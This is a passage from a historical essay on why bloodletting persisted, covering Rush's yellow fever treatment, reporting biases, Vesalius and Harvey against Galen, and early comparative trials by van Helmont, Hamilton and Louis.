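He later claimed to have cured more than 99 in 100 of the people who sought his help before 15 September, on the first day of their illness. He regretted that he could not supply a list, because most were poor people whose names he did not know. It's difficult to see how he could have known what happened to them. He had also given the recipe to the apothecaries, with directions to start the powders at the first headache, chill or sick stomach, so many of the people who took them probably had a milder illness.

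Rush's rival William Currie objected at the time that the patients Rush was curing had the ordinary autumn fever. He estimated that more than a thousand people in the city had that fever and only 40 or 50 had true yellow fever. His estimate of yellow fever cases was almost certainly much too low, but if most of Rush's patients did have a milder fever, a useless treatment would have looked very good. Rush replied that two epidemics of unequal force could not last long in the same place, so all the fevers in Philadelphia were one disease. He supported this rule by citing his thirty-three years of experience and the authority of Thomas Sydenham, a seventeenth-century English physician. Rush therefore relied partly on testimony to decide which patients counted as cures.

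When people said he drew too much blood, Rush answered in his *Account* that he had not lost a single patient whom he bled seven times or more. But a patient had to live long enough to be bled seven times. One of his colleagues took five days to reach that number, and a blacksmith had eight bleedings in seven days. Anyone who died on the third day after two bleedings was not in the group, even if the bleedings had killed him. Statisticians now call this immortal time bias.

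Rush could recognise such mistakes in other people's arguments. When Alexander Hamilton, the Secretary of the Treasury, recovered under a rival treatment of bark, wine and cold baths, Rush suggested that the case had been mild or Hamilton's constitution strong. He quoted Sydenham's remark that success does not prove a method, since some people recover under "the imprudent procedure of old women". He also questioned basing a general treatment on four or five cures, although his own confidence in mercury had begun with four.

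### Effects the patient could feel

Bleeding a patient has immediate effects. Rush reported that it slowed a racing pulse, ended delirium, stopped vomiting and let people sleep, and that some patients got up and walked across the room a few hours later. Some told him that their pain had gone before he finished binding the arm. Some of this was probably real, since losing a lot of blood lowers blood pressure and can make an agitated person quiet. These effects were much easier to observe than a five-point difference in recovery, though they were not evidence that the patient was more likely to live.

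Rush admitted that bleeding often increased pain, particularly in the head. One patient, Miss Redman, felt worse after three bleedings and better after the fourth. He concluded that moderate bleeding was dangerous because it stopped too soon. But if a physician keeps bleeding a patient until she improves, the improvement will always follow a bleeding, and the last bleeding will seem to have caused it.

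He justified this with a theory that the infection overstimulated the body and left it in "indirect debility", like a man pinned under a load slightly too heavy to lift. Bleeding was meant to lighten the load. He took both a strong, tense pulse and a slow or weak one as signs of too much stimulus, so he bled patients with either. When he had to explain why bleeding had killed patients in August, he said that it had removed the stimulus too suddenly. He found some benefit even in fatal cases, because he thought that bleeding made dying easier and slowed the decay of the corpse.

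Deaths increased again after the middle of September. Rush blamed rivals who recommended the opposite remedies, and doctors who told people they had only a cold, so that they sent for help too late. He also blamed supporters of the rival treatment for talking patients out of enough bleeding and purging, and patients for lying about how much blood they had lost. Some of these explanations may be true, since people probably did delay sending for help. But Rush never said what result would have persuaded him that bleeding did harm. He had counted the deaths of ten patients against bark and wine, so he could learn from an outcome when he had not yet committed himself to the treatment.

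Believers elsewhere have explained failure in similar ways. *Understanding Interpretations of and Responses to Childhood Fever in the Chikhwawa District of Malawi* describes focus groups in which people said that a traditional healer may fail to cure an illness caused by witchcraft because he is a fake, or because the spirits have decided against the child. Either explanation lets people keep believing in witchcraft after a cure fails.

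### Cobbett and the mortality records

In September 1793 Rush wrote that, with enough doctors and nurses, his method would soon make the fever no more dangerous than a common cold. William Cobbett, an English journalist in Philadelphia, used the city's mortality records to show that deaths kept rising after that, while more and more people used the method. According to Christ Church Philadelphia's *Benjamin Rush and Early American Medicine*, Cobbett claimed that Rush's treatment had cost more lives than it saved. Rush won a libel suit against him, but fewer patients came to Rush afterwards.

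The records were good evidence against Rush's boast, because a nearly certain cure in wide use should have reduced the deaths, but they were much weaker evidence that Rush killed his patients. Deaths rise in any growing epidemic, and the city's totals did not separate the people Rush bled from those who never saw a doctor, so Cobbett had no comparison group either.

There are better reasons to think he was right. The Mütter Museum's *Collection Chronicles* notes that eighteenth-century physicians often took too little blood to endanger the patient, whereas Rush's far larger bleedings could cause shock. Rush drew 70 or 80 ounces from many patients in five days, and 114 ounces by weight from one man, a sugar refiner. That is about three litres, or more than half of an adult's blood, although the body replaces some of the lost fluid between bleedings. He took more than 30 ounces from an eight-year-old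 girl. Both survived, and he presented them as successes, but he didn't list the people who lost similar amounts and died. Physicians had no good estimate of the harm until Pierre Louis and others began to compare groups of patients in the nineteenth century.

### Patients who say nothing

Healers and patients also learned about remedies from other people's reports, and those reports were a biased sample. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) compared Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with clinical trials of the diet. After six months, 64 of 69 reviewers (93 per cent) reported losing at least 10 kilograms, compared with 19 of 71 people (27 per cent) in a trial. The average loss was about 25 kilograms in the reviews and about 7 in the trials.

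They found a smaller gap for herbal and vitamin pills that claim to improve fertility. Among reviewers who had used the pills for about one menstrual cycle, 53 per cent reported a pregnancy, compared with 38 per cent of women in the first cycle of a German study, although that study excluded couples with fertility problems. The gap was smaller in the second cycle and no longer statistically significant in the third.

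The researchers think that people with good outcomes are more likely to write reviews. They checked whether fake reviews could explain the diet result and found a similar exaggeration in every period from 1996 to 2012, which would be unlikely if a publisher had paid for a batch of them. Other differences between reviewers and trial participants are harder to rule out. Reviewers may have been heavier at the start than the women in the trial, and people who write after six months have usually kept to the diet, while trials also follow people who quit. These differences matter less to a reader choosing a diet, because the reviews are misleading either way. In an experiment, people preferred a diet with typical Amazon reviews to one whose reviews the researchers had selected and edited to match the clinical results. The star ratings and general enthusiasm seemed to drive this preference, because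 exaggerated weight loss alone had no effect.

De Barra and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that a worse remedy can have a better reputation even when the same reporting bias affects all remedies. They assume that people are more likely to report better outcomes, and that learners hear from unlimited numbers of honest informants and choose the treatment with the best average report. They prove that, for any treatment whose results vary, there can be a strictly worse one with a better reputation. A treatment that turns terrible outcomes into mediocre ones lowers its average report, because people report the mediocre outcomes but would not have reported the terrible ones.

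De Barra and colleagues suggest that patients' deaths may have helped the reputation of bloodletting, because the dead could not report bad results. Suppose that, of the 85 untreated patients who recover in the earlier example, 60 regain full health and 25 remain frail. Suppose also that the five extra deaths from bleeding are all among the frail. The healer's surviving patients will then be 60 healthy people and 20 frail ones, so 75 per cent of them are in full health, compared with 71 per cent of the untreated survivors. Someone who compares only the survivors could conclude that bleeding makes people healthier.

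### Remedies that stay on show

Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, considered another way in which a remedy can benefit from failing. In their model, a sick person uses a remedy, and other sick people see it and sometimes adopt it. Observers don't judge whether it works. Users do judge, and the more slowly they recover, the sooner they give it up. In the simplest version, people fall ill once and stop using the remedy when they recover. The average number of converts that each user makes is then

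converts = c / (r + q + d)

where c is the number of observers a sick user converts in a year, r is the rate of recovery, q the rate at which users give up, and d the death rate, which is very small here. A good remedy lowers q, because satisfied users keep to it. But it also raises r, and a person who recovers quickly has little time to convert anyone.

Suppose that the illness lasts two months on average if untreated (so r is 6 a year), that a sick user converts one observer a month, and that the user of a useless remedy gives it up after about six months if he is still ill. These values are close to those Tanaka and colleagues used. The middle column below shows the number of converts under these assumptions, and the last column shows the number if users are four times slower to give up.

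| Remedy | Length of illness | Converts per user | Converts if users are more persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the illness | 4 months | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Does nothing | 2 months | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Halves the illness | 1 month | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A remedy spreads only if each user makes more than one convert on average. So the useless remedy spreads, while the effective one gains barely enough converts to replace its users. If custom or expense makes people persist with a remedy, the harmful one spreads most.

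Effective remedies usually do better if people continue to demonstrate them after recovering, or if the illness keeps coming back. Tanaka and colleagues think this is why foods cause less controversy than treatments, since hunger returns every day and everyone can see whether a meal relieves it.

The assumption that observers ignore results is extreme, because people talk to each other, and Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that conversation could sometimes remove the effect. Their model is of people who treat themselves, so it applies less well to a physician, who has his own reasons to continue. But it does fit Rush's advice to bleed patients every day for as long as the fever lasted, because the households where bleeding did least good would have seen the most of it.

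### How often a diviner has to be right

A diviner's prediction can be plainly wrong, so Ze Hong and Joseph Henrich asked why people who care about accuracy still believe in divination (the use of supernatural means to find out hidden facts). *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (2021) reports their four months of fieldwork among the Yi and the Wa, two farming peoples of south-west China. Of 76 villagers, 96 per cent thought that some diviners were better than others, and people would consult a second diviner as they might a second doctor. When 47 Yi adults estimated how often divination or magic works, the average answer was 64 per cent, and only 9 per cent said never. Hong and Henrich suspect that people's real estimates are higher, because the interviewer was an outsider and the question may have sounded sceptical.

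The villagers therefore expected some failures, and pointed out that doctors sometimes get a diagnosis wrong too. This made the belief harder to refute, because a single wrong prediction would not surprise someone who expected the diviner to be wrong a third of the time.

Hong and Henrich built a formal model in which people combine what seems plausible to them with their own experience, other people's testimony and other people's behaviour. They found three sources of overconfidence, which some simple numbers can illustrate:

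- People start with a strong belief. If a woman grows up as confident as if she had seen a diviner succeed 30 times in 40, and then sees him succeed five times in ten, her estimate falls only from 75 per cent to 70.
- People report failures less often than successes. If a diviner who guesses the sex of unborn children is right 50 times in 100, and people mention every success but only half the failures, listeners hear of 50 successes and 25 failures. They will think that he is right two times in three.
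- People infer belief from behaviour. A father who has serious doubts may still sacrifice a chicken for his sick child because it costs him little, and his neighbours will count him as a believer.

The numbers in the second example happen to give a result close to the Yi average, but this doesn't show that underreporting produced that average. Hong and Henrich's survey also combined divination with magic in general, and many villagers prefer modern medicine where they can see that it works.

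The Yi even have a procedure for checking a diagnosis. After one diviner has named the animal to sacrifice, another can burn a sheep's shoulder blade and read the cracks to see whether the sacrifice will succeed. If the signs are bad, the client starts again and continues until they are good. Unlike a real replication, this can only end in agreement, because the client stops only when the signs are good. A later article, *Instrumentality, empiricism, and rationality in Nuosu divination* (Hong and Henrich, 2025), argues that diviners among the Nuosu, a Yi people, evaluate outcomes and refine their methods over time. Many healers, including Rush, probably did the same, but they still made errors.

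### Did bleeding persist because it sometimes worked?

Some of the old remedies certainly worked, which could be a simpler explanation for why people kept using them. De Barra and colleagues mention Yoruba healers in West Africa, who used smallpox scabs to give people a mild infection and lasting immunity, and the malaria drug artemisinin, which comes from ancient Chinese medicine. They add that healers who had seen many similar cases could tell a family what the illness was and how it would probably develop, which was worth paying for even if the treatment was useless.

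Removing blood also helps in a few diseases. In haemochromatosis, regular bleeding gradually removes the surplus iron, because red blood cells are rich in it. In polycythaemia vera, it makes thick blood thinner and less likely to clot. Doctors also bleed patients with porphyria cutanea tarda, a blistering skin disease that excess iron makes worse. Surgeons sometimes use leeches to drain a reattached finger when its veins can't carry the blood away.

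Polycythaemia supports the objection best. A red-faced patient with headaches and dizziness looks like a person with too much blood, and he may well feel better soon after losing some. A physician could have remembered a few such patients all his life. Haemochromatosis supports the objection less, because the benefit of losing blood takes months to appear and is largely the prevention of further damage.

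But the diseases that bleeding helps are uncommon, and physicians mostly bled people with fevers and inflammations. If physicians had been learning from the successes, they would probably have gradually confined bleeding to the patients it helped, and healers elsewhere would not have used it for as many complaints as Miton and her colleagues found. The real successes probably made it easier to believe in bleeding, but they can't explain why physicians used it so widely.

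Bleeding may also have looked good compared with the alternatives. Besides bleeding and mercury, Rush's directions for yellow fever included plenty to drink, light food, fresh air and clean surroundings, while his rivals were giving their patients wine and opium and throwing buckets of water over them. His patients might have done better than theirs but worse than they would have without the bleeding and mercury.

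Experience had once counted against bleeding for yellow fever. Rush reports that an old Philadelphian remembered the outbreak of 1741, when doctors found that bleeding had fatal results and gave it up. Rush didn't dispute this, but he thought bleeding might have recovered its reputation if the doctors had drawn the blood more gradually or waited for cooler weather.

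## Dissection and measurement against Galen's anatomy and physiology

Nobody could see at the bedside whether bleeding saved lives, but Galen's anatomy should have been much easier to check. An anatomist needed only a corpse and a knife to find out whether the human brain has a network of arteries beneath it, as Galen claimed. Yet Italian physicians dissected human bodies for more than two centuries and mostly went on describing what Galen had described.

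### Animal organs and invisible pores

According to the Edward Worth Library, the Flemish anatomist Andreas Vesalius (1514–1564) realised from his own dissections and a close reading of the texts that Galen had never cut open a human body. Galen's descriptions of humans included some organs from the animals he had dissected. The best-known example is the *rete mirabile* ("wonderful net"), a knot of fine arteries at the base of the brain that sheep, oxen and pigs have but humans don't. Later anatomists also followed Galen in describing the human liver as having five lobes, which is closer to a dog's.

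Galen's belief in pores in the heart came from his theory of the blood. He held that the liver makes blood from food and that the veins carry it out to the body, which uses it up. A little of this blood had to reach the left side of the heart, where it mixed with air from the lungs to form the "vital spirits" that the arteries distributed. Galen therefore supposed that blood seeped through tiny pores in the septum, the thick wall between the heart's two main chambers. The septum has pits in its surface, and his theory required them to go all the way through. He can't have copied the pores from his animals, because healthy adult pigs and monkeys don't have them either. *The Study of Man* (Debus, 1978) treats these openings as the key to the whole system.

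### A hundred heads

Dissection became more common in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, but according to *Historical (cultural) view of the heart and cardiovascular system*, it was done mainly to confirm accepted teaching, and people learned fairly little from it. Mondino de' Luzzi of Bologna described the liver as having five lobes even though he had dissected human bodies. His manual remained in use until Vesalius replaced it.

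Berengario da Carpi, who taught at Bologna in the early sixteenth century, wrote that he had dissected "more than a hundred heads almost solely for the sake of this *rete*" and still didn't understand it, in a passage translated in *Berengario da Carpi and the Renaissance of Brain Anatomy*. He had often touched something like a tangle of vessels near the pituitary gland, but he couldn't tell whether it was Galen's network. Galen had placed part of the network in the dura mater, the tough membrane around the brain, so Berengario thought the membrane might be hiding the rest. He was willing to conclude that Galen had erred, but the error he had in mind was about where the arteries divide.

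Berengario's hundred failed searches were good evidence that the structure Galen described didn't exist, but he largely concluded that it was hard to find, which was reasonable if he thought Galen was nearly always right. *Milestones in Understanding Pulmonary Circulation* points out that even Leonardo da Vinci, who drew the heart better than anyone before him, put small pores in the septum.

According to *Life and Writings of Vesalius*, Vesalius had noticed long before he took the chair of anatomy at Padua in 1537 that Galen's descriptions didn't fit human bodies. But he feared his own eyes were at fault, and he lectured on Galen's work three times without daring to mention the errors. His printed anatomical drawings of 1538 still show Galen's network under the brain and five-lobed liver.

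### What Vesalius did differently

Professors of anatomy usually left dissection to a surgeon or barber. Vesalius did his own dissections and used drawings to show students what they were looking at, as Washington University's *Vesalius in Italy, and Writing the Fabrica* describes. A student named Baldasar Heseler took notes on the public course Vesalius gave at Bologna in 1540. *The role of Vesalius and his contemporaries* quotes Heseler's account of Vesalius correcting "many false opinions" using three human bodies and six dogs.

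The number of human bodies Vesalius dissected can hardly explain his success. Biesbrouck and Steeno can date only thirteen with certainty to the years before 1543, though he may have had more, and Berengario had examined over a hundred heads. Comparing humans with dogs was probably more important. An anatomist who finds that a human lacks something Galen described has to decide whether to trust Galen or himself. If he then finds it in an animal, he can see that Galen described the animal correctly but was wrong to apply the description to people. Vesalius used this comparison in *De humani corporis fabrica* ("On the Fabric of the Human Body", 1543), where one illustration shows a human skull propped on a dog's. In the same book, he denied that humans have the *rete mirabile*.

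Vesalius was less direct about the heart. According to the translation in *Breaking with Galen*, he wrote in 1543 that none of the pits in the septum goes through to the other side, as far as the senses can detect. He added that we must therefore admire the Creator's skill in making blood seep through invisible passages. *Breaking with Galen* reads this as a struggle to reconcile what he saw with accepted belief, while other historians read it as a polite way of expressing doubt. Either way, a reader in 1543 could go on believing that blood passed through the septum. In the 1555 edition Vesalius dropped the remark and, as Hektoen International notes, clearly denied that the passages existed.

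Even then, Vesalius kept most of Galen's physiology. *The Heart Renaissance* lists three beliefs he never gave up: that the liver makes blood, that the body consumes it, and that the heart is a furnace. Gabriele Fallopius, a later anatomist at Padua who admired Vesalius's methods, soon found other places in the book where Vesalius had relied on ancient authority.

The anatomists of Paris were more hostile. They accused Vesalius of misunderstanding Galen, and his old teacher Jacques Dubois, known as Sylvius, suggested that Galen had been right and the human body had changed since. No dissection of a sixteenth-century corpse could count against this claim, which resembles Alexander Ross's suggestion that the ancients had hotter garlic. Sprengel's *A Concise History of the Principal Discoveries in Anatomy* describes an anatomist, evidently Sylvius, who generally observed accurately but treated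 every departure from Galen as a deviation from the natural state.

Once anatomists denied that the septum had pores, they needed another route for blood to get from the right side of the heart to the left, and some concluded that it went through the lungs. Ibn al-Nafis had proposed this in the thirteenth century, but few Europeans knew his work. Michael Servetus and Realdo Colombo proposed it again in the sixteenth. They were right, but *The Galenic Heart in the Gothic Cathedral* argues that such corrections did not undermine Galen's system as a whole. An anatomist could accept Colombo's route and still believe that the liver continuously made new blood, which the flesh used up.

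### Harvey's arithmetic

Dissection could not settle whether blood circulates, since a corpse looks much the same either way. William Harvey (1578–1657), a London physician who had studied at Padua, settled the question mainly by estimating how much blood the heart pumps. In *On The Motion Of The Heart And Blood In Animals* (1628), he started from the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body, which he had found to hold more than two ounces in a corpse. He supposed that each beat expels between an eighth and a quarter of the contents, and then used figures as low as one drachm, an eighth of an ounce. This is less than his own assumptions allow, because the smallest capacity he considered was one and a half ounces, and an eighth of that is one and a half drachms.

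He was just as cautious about the pulse. He assumed a thousand beats in half an hour, or about 33 a minute, although he knew that some hearts beat two, three or even four thousand times in that period. A thousand drachms are 125 ounces, or 10 pounds 5 ounces in the apothecaries' pound of twelve ounces. The first two columns below give his figures, and the others convert them to modern units, assuming that an adult has about five litres of blood.

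| Blood per beat | Total in half an hour | In kilograms | Time to pass five litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drachm | 10 lb 5 oz | 3.9 | 41 minutes |
| 2 drachms | 20 lb 10 oz | 7.8 | 20 minutes |
| ½ ounce | 41 lb 8 oz | 15.6 | 10 minutes |
| 1 ounce | 83 lb 4 oz | 31.1 | 5 minutes |

Harvey claimed that, by each of his estimates, the heart passes more blood in half an hour than the whole body contains. For a grown man, his lowest estimate falls slightly short of this. But he said his conclusion would stand even if the blood took an hour or a whole day to pass.

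At one drachm a beat, the heart pumps about 187 kilograms of blood a day. If all of it were new, a man would have to eat and drink more than twice his own weight every day, and his flesh would have to use up blood at the same rate. Otherwise, as Harvey pointed out, the veins would run dry and the arteries would burst. The same blood must therefore return from the arteries to the veins and pass through the heart again.

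Harvey argued that a heart that visibly fills and shrinks must expel an amount of blood in proportion. He rejected as contrary to sense and reason the idea that a chamber holding two ounces could fill, contract hard and squeeze out a single drop. A defender of Galen who replied that the heart expels much less than a drachm would have to accept roughly that amount. If a man ate and drank three kilograms a day and turned all of it into blood, that would supply about a sixteenth of a gram, or roughly one drop, for each beat at Harvey's slow pulse.

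The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on accurate numbers. A resting heart pumps about five litres a minute, roughly forty times Harvey's lowest estimate. Stanford's *William Harvey (1578-1657)* credits him with a different calculation, in which two ounces a beat at 72 beats a minute make 8,640 ounces an hour. That is close to the true output, but it isn't the calculation in his chapter on quantity, and an opponent could have called its figures too high.

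Harvey also answered the objection that food might supply the blood, since a cow can give several gallons of milk a day, all of it from her food. He replied that the heart moves that much blood in an hour or two. To the objection that blood rushes out only when someone cuts an artery, he answered that the heart must expel its contents at every beat in an uninjured body too. He described opening a live snake and pinching the great vein just before the heart. The vessel between his fingers and the heart emptied almost at once, and the heart grew pale. When he pinched the artery instead, the heart swelled and turned purple.

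Much of this evidence was old. Galen had reported that a single cut artery can drain the body of blood in half an hour, and butchers knew that they could drain an ox in less than a quarter of an hour, but they had never had a reason to work out what this implied about food. Harvey also drew on the ancients. He compared the circulation to Aristotle's account of how water rises as vapour and returns as rain, and he quoted Galen on the valves of the heart for readers who "admit nothing unless upon authority".

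### The bleeder's bandage

Harvey's other main experiment used the bandage tied round the arm before bloodletting. He tied it so tightly that the pulse at the wrist stopped. The artery above the bandage swelled and throbbed, while the hand kept its colour and slowly cooled. He then loosened it to the usual tightness for bloodletting, which lets blood through the deep arteries but squeezes the veins shut. The hand flushed at once, and after ten or twelve beats it was swollen with blood, and the veins stood out below the bandage but not above it. When he took the bandage off, the veins emptied towards the heart and the person felt something cold moving up the arm.

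Blood enters the arm by the arteries and leaves it by the veins. Physicians had explained the swelling below a bandage by saying that the bandage "drew" blood through heat, pain or a vacuum. Harvey noted that the hand swells without heat or pain, and that nothing swells above the bandage, where the pressure is just as great.

Anyone who had bled a patient had seen part of this experiment. For centuries, bleeders had tied a bandage above the place they meant to cut, and the blood had flowed. If the veins carried blood outwards from the liver, as Galen taught, a bandage there would have stopped the flow, and they would have had to tie it below.

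### The missing connection

Harvey could not show how blood gets from the arteries to the veins. He thought it passed either through direct junctions between the vessels or through pores in the flesh, but he had seen neither. An opponent could fairly ask why these invisible passages were better than Galen's invisible pores. Harvey answered that the quantity of blood and the bandage experiments meant there had to be some passage, whereas the evidence for Galen's pores was mostly that his theory needed them. In 1661, four years after Harvey's death, the Italian anatomist Marcello Malpighi found the passages with a microscope. They were capillaries, which are too fine to see with the naked eye.

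Harvey showed his evidence to colleagues at the College of Physicians for more than nine years before he published his book, and he still feared he might make enemies of "mankind at large". The biographer John Aubrey, who knew him, recorded that the book greatly harmed his practice at first. In Paris the anatomist Jean Riolan called him a "circulator", a word for a travelling quack. On a visit to Germany, Harvey publicly demonstrated the circulation to Caspar Hofmann, a professor who opposed it. According to *Harvey*, an old and very partisan medical article, he convinced everyone present except Hofmann.

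Sources broadly agree that most European physicians had accepted Harvey's discovery of the circulation by the time he died in 1657, about thirty years after he published it. Some in Paris held out longer, and in *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673) Molière made fun of a young doctor who was proud of his thesis against the circulators. The editor's note to one English edition of Harvey's book claims that his own country accepted the discovery at once, but this is hard to reconcile with the loss of his patients.

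### Bleeding after the circulation

Physicians had chosen which vein to open according to the part of the body that was ill. *When DNA Mutations Interplay with Cellular Proliferation*, a history of theories of cancer, explains why this no longer made sense once people knew that the same blood circulates through the whole body. By Harvey's slowest estimate, blood near an inflamed lung could be in the patient's foot within the hour. According to a heading in the same article, the discovery of circulation ended bloodletting, but physicians continued the practice for about two more centuries.

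Harvey himself continued to recommend bloodletting. In his later book on the generation of animals (in English on Project Gutenberg), he argued that the principle of life resides in the blood. He denied that bleeding must therefore shorten life, because "daily experience" showed that it helped in many diseases, and he called it the foremost of the general remedies. He thought that nosebleeds and menstruation were nature's way of bleeding people, and that idle, well-fed young people who had neither a nosebleed nor an opened vein were liable to fever or smallpox.

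Harvey could consistently defend bloodletting after discovering the circulation. His reasons for bleeding were that a patient had too much blood or that the blood was corrupt. The circulation shows that the body doesn't make and use up its blood every hour, but it rules out neither of these. His 1628 book even helps with the procedure by explaining how tight the bandage should be and why the flow weakens when the patient feels faint. Later physicians, including Benjamin Rush, found new reasons for bleeding in the new physiology.

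Harvey's own prescriptions were just as traditional. *Was William Harvey's commitment to experimentation reflected in his clinical practice* analyses two that he wrote for Aubrey in 1653 and 1655. Both were purges against an abscess, with ingredients such as senna, rhubarb and hellebore. They fitted Galen's theory and would have emptied Aubrey's bowels, but would probably have done nothing for an abscess. The College of Physicians still required new members to know Galen's texts, and confirmed this in its 1647 statutes.

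Galen says that treatment means applying remedies known to work, and beside this passage Harvey wrote, "How can this be discovered except by experiment?" But he also noted that many excellent treatments can't be tested at all, and that no two people suffer from a disease in the same way. He had no method for dealing with this. His calculation against Galen's theory worked because the theory was wrong by such a large factor that rough figures and a few bodies were enough to expose it. The effect of bleeding on a patient's chances was far too small to detect that way.

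Bleeding seems to have become more popular in England after Harvey. In 1681 Griffith, a fellow of Harvey's College, complained in *A-la-mode Phlebotomy No Good Fashion* that physicians were bleeding patients on a scale "formerly unheard of". According to the Edward Worth Library's *Bleeding and Purging*, an improved lancet was named after Richard Lower, who continued Harvey's research on the heart, and a surgical book of the period praised it for making bleeding safer.

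Bleeding continued long after Harvey discovered the circulation. *Life and Writings of Botalli*, an American article of 1861, reports that thirty or forty years earlier, some two centuries after Harvey's book, patients distrusted a doctor who was against bleeding. *The Story of the Discovery of the Circulation*, an address of 1906, repeats a historian's opinion that the discovery ended the theory of the four humours, but even if it did, it did not end bleeding.

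## Counting patients, and the decline of bloodletting

Bloodletting continued after Harvey's discoveries. Its effect on a patient's chances of survival was too small for a single healer to notice, so to measure it, someone had to count the deaths in two groups of patients who were alike except for the bloodletting.

It is hard to make the groups alike when a physician chooses whom to bleed, because he will go by the patient's condition. Drawing lots takes the choice away from him. If 100 of 500 patients are frail and the 500 are divided into halves by lot, then nineteen times in twenty each half will get between 41 and 59 of the frail ones. Drawing lots also tends to spread the old, the poor and the drinkers evenly between the halves, along with people who differ in ways nobody has thought of.

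### Van Helmont's wager

Around 1643 Jan Baptista van Helmont, the Flemish physician who called bleeding a Moloch, challenged the Galenists to take 200 or 500 poor people with fevers and pleurisy from hospitals and army camps, divide them in two and cast lots to decide who treated which half. He would treat his half without bleeding or noticeable purging, the Galenists would treat theirs as they pleased, and "we shall see how many funerals each of us will have". Each side would stake 300 florins, and van Helmont swore to give up his opinions if he lost. His son published the challenge in 1648, more than three years after van Helmont's death.

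The James Lind Library's *A challenge to Galenic medical theory and practice* translates the passage and points out that van Helmont set no date for counting the funerals, and that his Latin leaves unclear whether the lots would assign patients one by one or only decide which side got which ready-made half. If someone had put the sicker patients in one half, a single draw would have given each side an equal chance of getting them, but the halves would still have been unequal. Donaldson (2016) notes that people have regarded the challenge as the first proposal to randomise a clinical trial. The Latin more naturally describes a single draw, which is randomisation only in a weak sense.

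Van Helmont proposed enough patients for a sensible wager. If bleeding raised deaths from 15 in a hundred to 20 and his own remedies did nothing, he would have had fewer funerals than the Galenists more than nine times in ten with 500 patients, and about four times in five with 200.

The contest almost certainly never took place. Van Helmont would have boasted if he had won, and if he had lost, he could hardly have kept writing as he did after promising to recant. The Galenists also had a principled reason to refuse. They thought illness was a disturbance of each patient's own balance, so they recognised kinds of sick people rather than kinds of disease, and they expected reason to find the right treatment for each person. On that view, counting funerals among 250 assorted strangers would teach a physician very little.

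According to *van Helmont, Osler and blood letting*, van Helmont believed that bleeding harmed patients by removing pure blood and leaving the impure blood more concentrated. He was wrong about this, but counting outcomes doesn't require the right theory. He could have won the wager for a reason unrelated to impure blood, and patients would still have benefited.

### Three surgeons in the Peninsular War

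In the late eighteenth century several British physicians began to tabulate their patients. John Clark, who founded a dispensary in Newcastle, grouped his by age, sex and the month they fell ill. Such tables could not show what a treatment did without a comparison group.

In 1816 an army surgeon, Alexander Lesassier Hamilton, described a controlled trial of bloodletting at the end of his Edinburgh thesis on camp fever. The James Lind Library's *Alexander Lesassier Hamilton's 1816 report of a controlled trial of bloodletting* gives the relevant paragraph. During the Peninsular War, Hamilton and two other surgeons admitted 366 sick soldiers in turn, so that each surgeon received a third. He wrote that the men had the same care and comforts as nearly as possible. Hamilton and his colleague Anderson never used the lancet, but the third surgeon did. Anderson lost two patients, Hamilton four and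 the third surgeon thirty-five.

Of the 244 men in the two unbled groups, 6 died (2.5 per cent), compared with 35 of the 122 in the third surgeon's group (29 per cent). If the groups had had the same risk of death, the chance of 35 or more of the 41 deaths occurring in his group would be less than one in a billion. Assigning patients to surgeons in turn works much like drawing lots, provided nobody changes the order to steer a particular man to a particular surgeon. But only one surgeon bled his patients, so the figures can't separate the effect of bleeding from that of anything else he did differently.

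There is also doubt about whether the trial happened. Hamilton's very detailed diaries don't mention it, and his biographer, Lisa Rosner, judged that the report is "almost certainly a fabrication". The James Lind Library defends Hamilton, pointing out that Anderson did serve in the war, and that Hamilton kept records obsessively and earned a citation in general orders for his hospital administration. It concedes that he was unreliable with women and creditors, but sees no strong reason to doubt his account.

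The size of the reported gap is another reason for suspicion. By the formula given earlier, fewer than thirty patients in each group would be enough to detect it. If bleeding killed one feverish soldier in four, a surgeon who moved from a hospital that bled to one that didn't would probably have noticed within a season. Even if Hamilton made the trial up, though, he evidently thought that rotation and equal conditions would impress his examiners, so the idea of a fair comparison was respectable in Edinburgh by 1816.

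It seems to have had no influence on practice. In the 1830s the solicitor for Hamilton's wife in a divorce case left Hamilton's papers in a trunk at the Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh, and nobody catalogued them in detail until 1987.

### Louis and the numerical method

Pierre-Charles-Alexandre Louis (1787–1872) practised in Odessa before returning to Paris in 1820. He spent years in the wards of La Charité hospital, recording cases and performing autopsies, and never held a post at the medical school. François Broussais, who treated fevers with leeches, was then at the height of his influence, and France imported 42 million leeches in 1833. Louis doubted Broussais's theory and published his own figures on bleeding, first in an 1828 article and then in a book, *Recherches sur les effets de la saignée dans quelques maladies inflammatoires* (1835), which appeared in English in Boston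 a year later.

Louis carefully chose 77 patients for his study of pneumonia, all of whom had been in perfect health when the illness began. When two modern researchers showed one of his case descriptions to 43 chest physicians, all of them agreed that it was pneumonia. Louis determined the day each patient fell ill and grouped them by the day of their first bleeding. The James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy* reports the results.

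| | First bleeding on days 1–4 | First bleeding on days 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 41 | 36 |
| Average age | 41 | 38 |
| Deaths | 18 (44%) | 9 (25%) |
| Average length of illness | 3 days shorter | 3 days longer |

Early bleeding was thus associated with a shorter illness and far more deaths. Louis called the second result "startling and apparently absurd". He attributed part of it to age, since the group bled early had nearly twice as many patients over fifty as the group bled later. He also saw that patients first bled on the sixth or seventh day might already have passed the worst of the disease, so he compared the severity of symptoms in the two groups and found no difference.

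All 77 patients were bled, so Louis's comparison of early with late bleeding could not show what bleeding itself did. If bleeding raised the death rate equally whether done early or late, the two groups would have died at the same rate, just as they would if bleeding were harmless. Some later accounts miss this. Stewart, for instance, describes the study as a comparison of patients who were bled with patients who were not.

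Even as a study of timing, the comparison of early and late bleeding suffers from immortal time bias, because patients had to survive to the fifth day to join the late group. Rush's count of his most heavily bled patients had the same bias. The shorter illness among patients bled early may also be misleading. If early bleeding killed the weakest patients, who would have recovered slowly, the survivors would have recovered faster on average even if bleeding sped up nobody's recovery.

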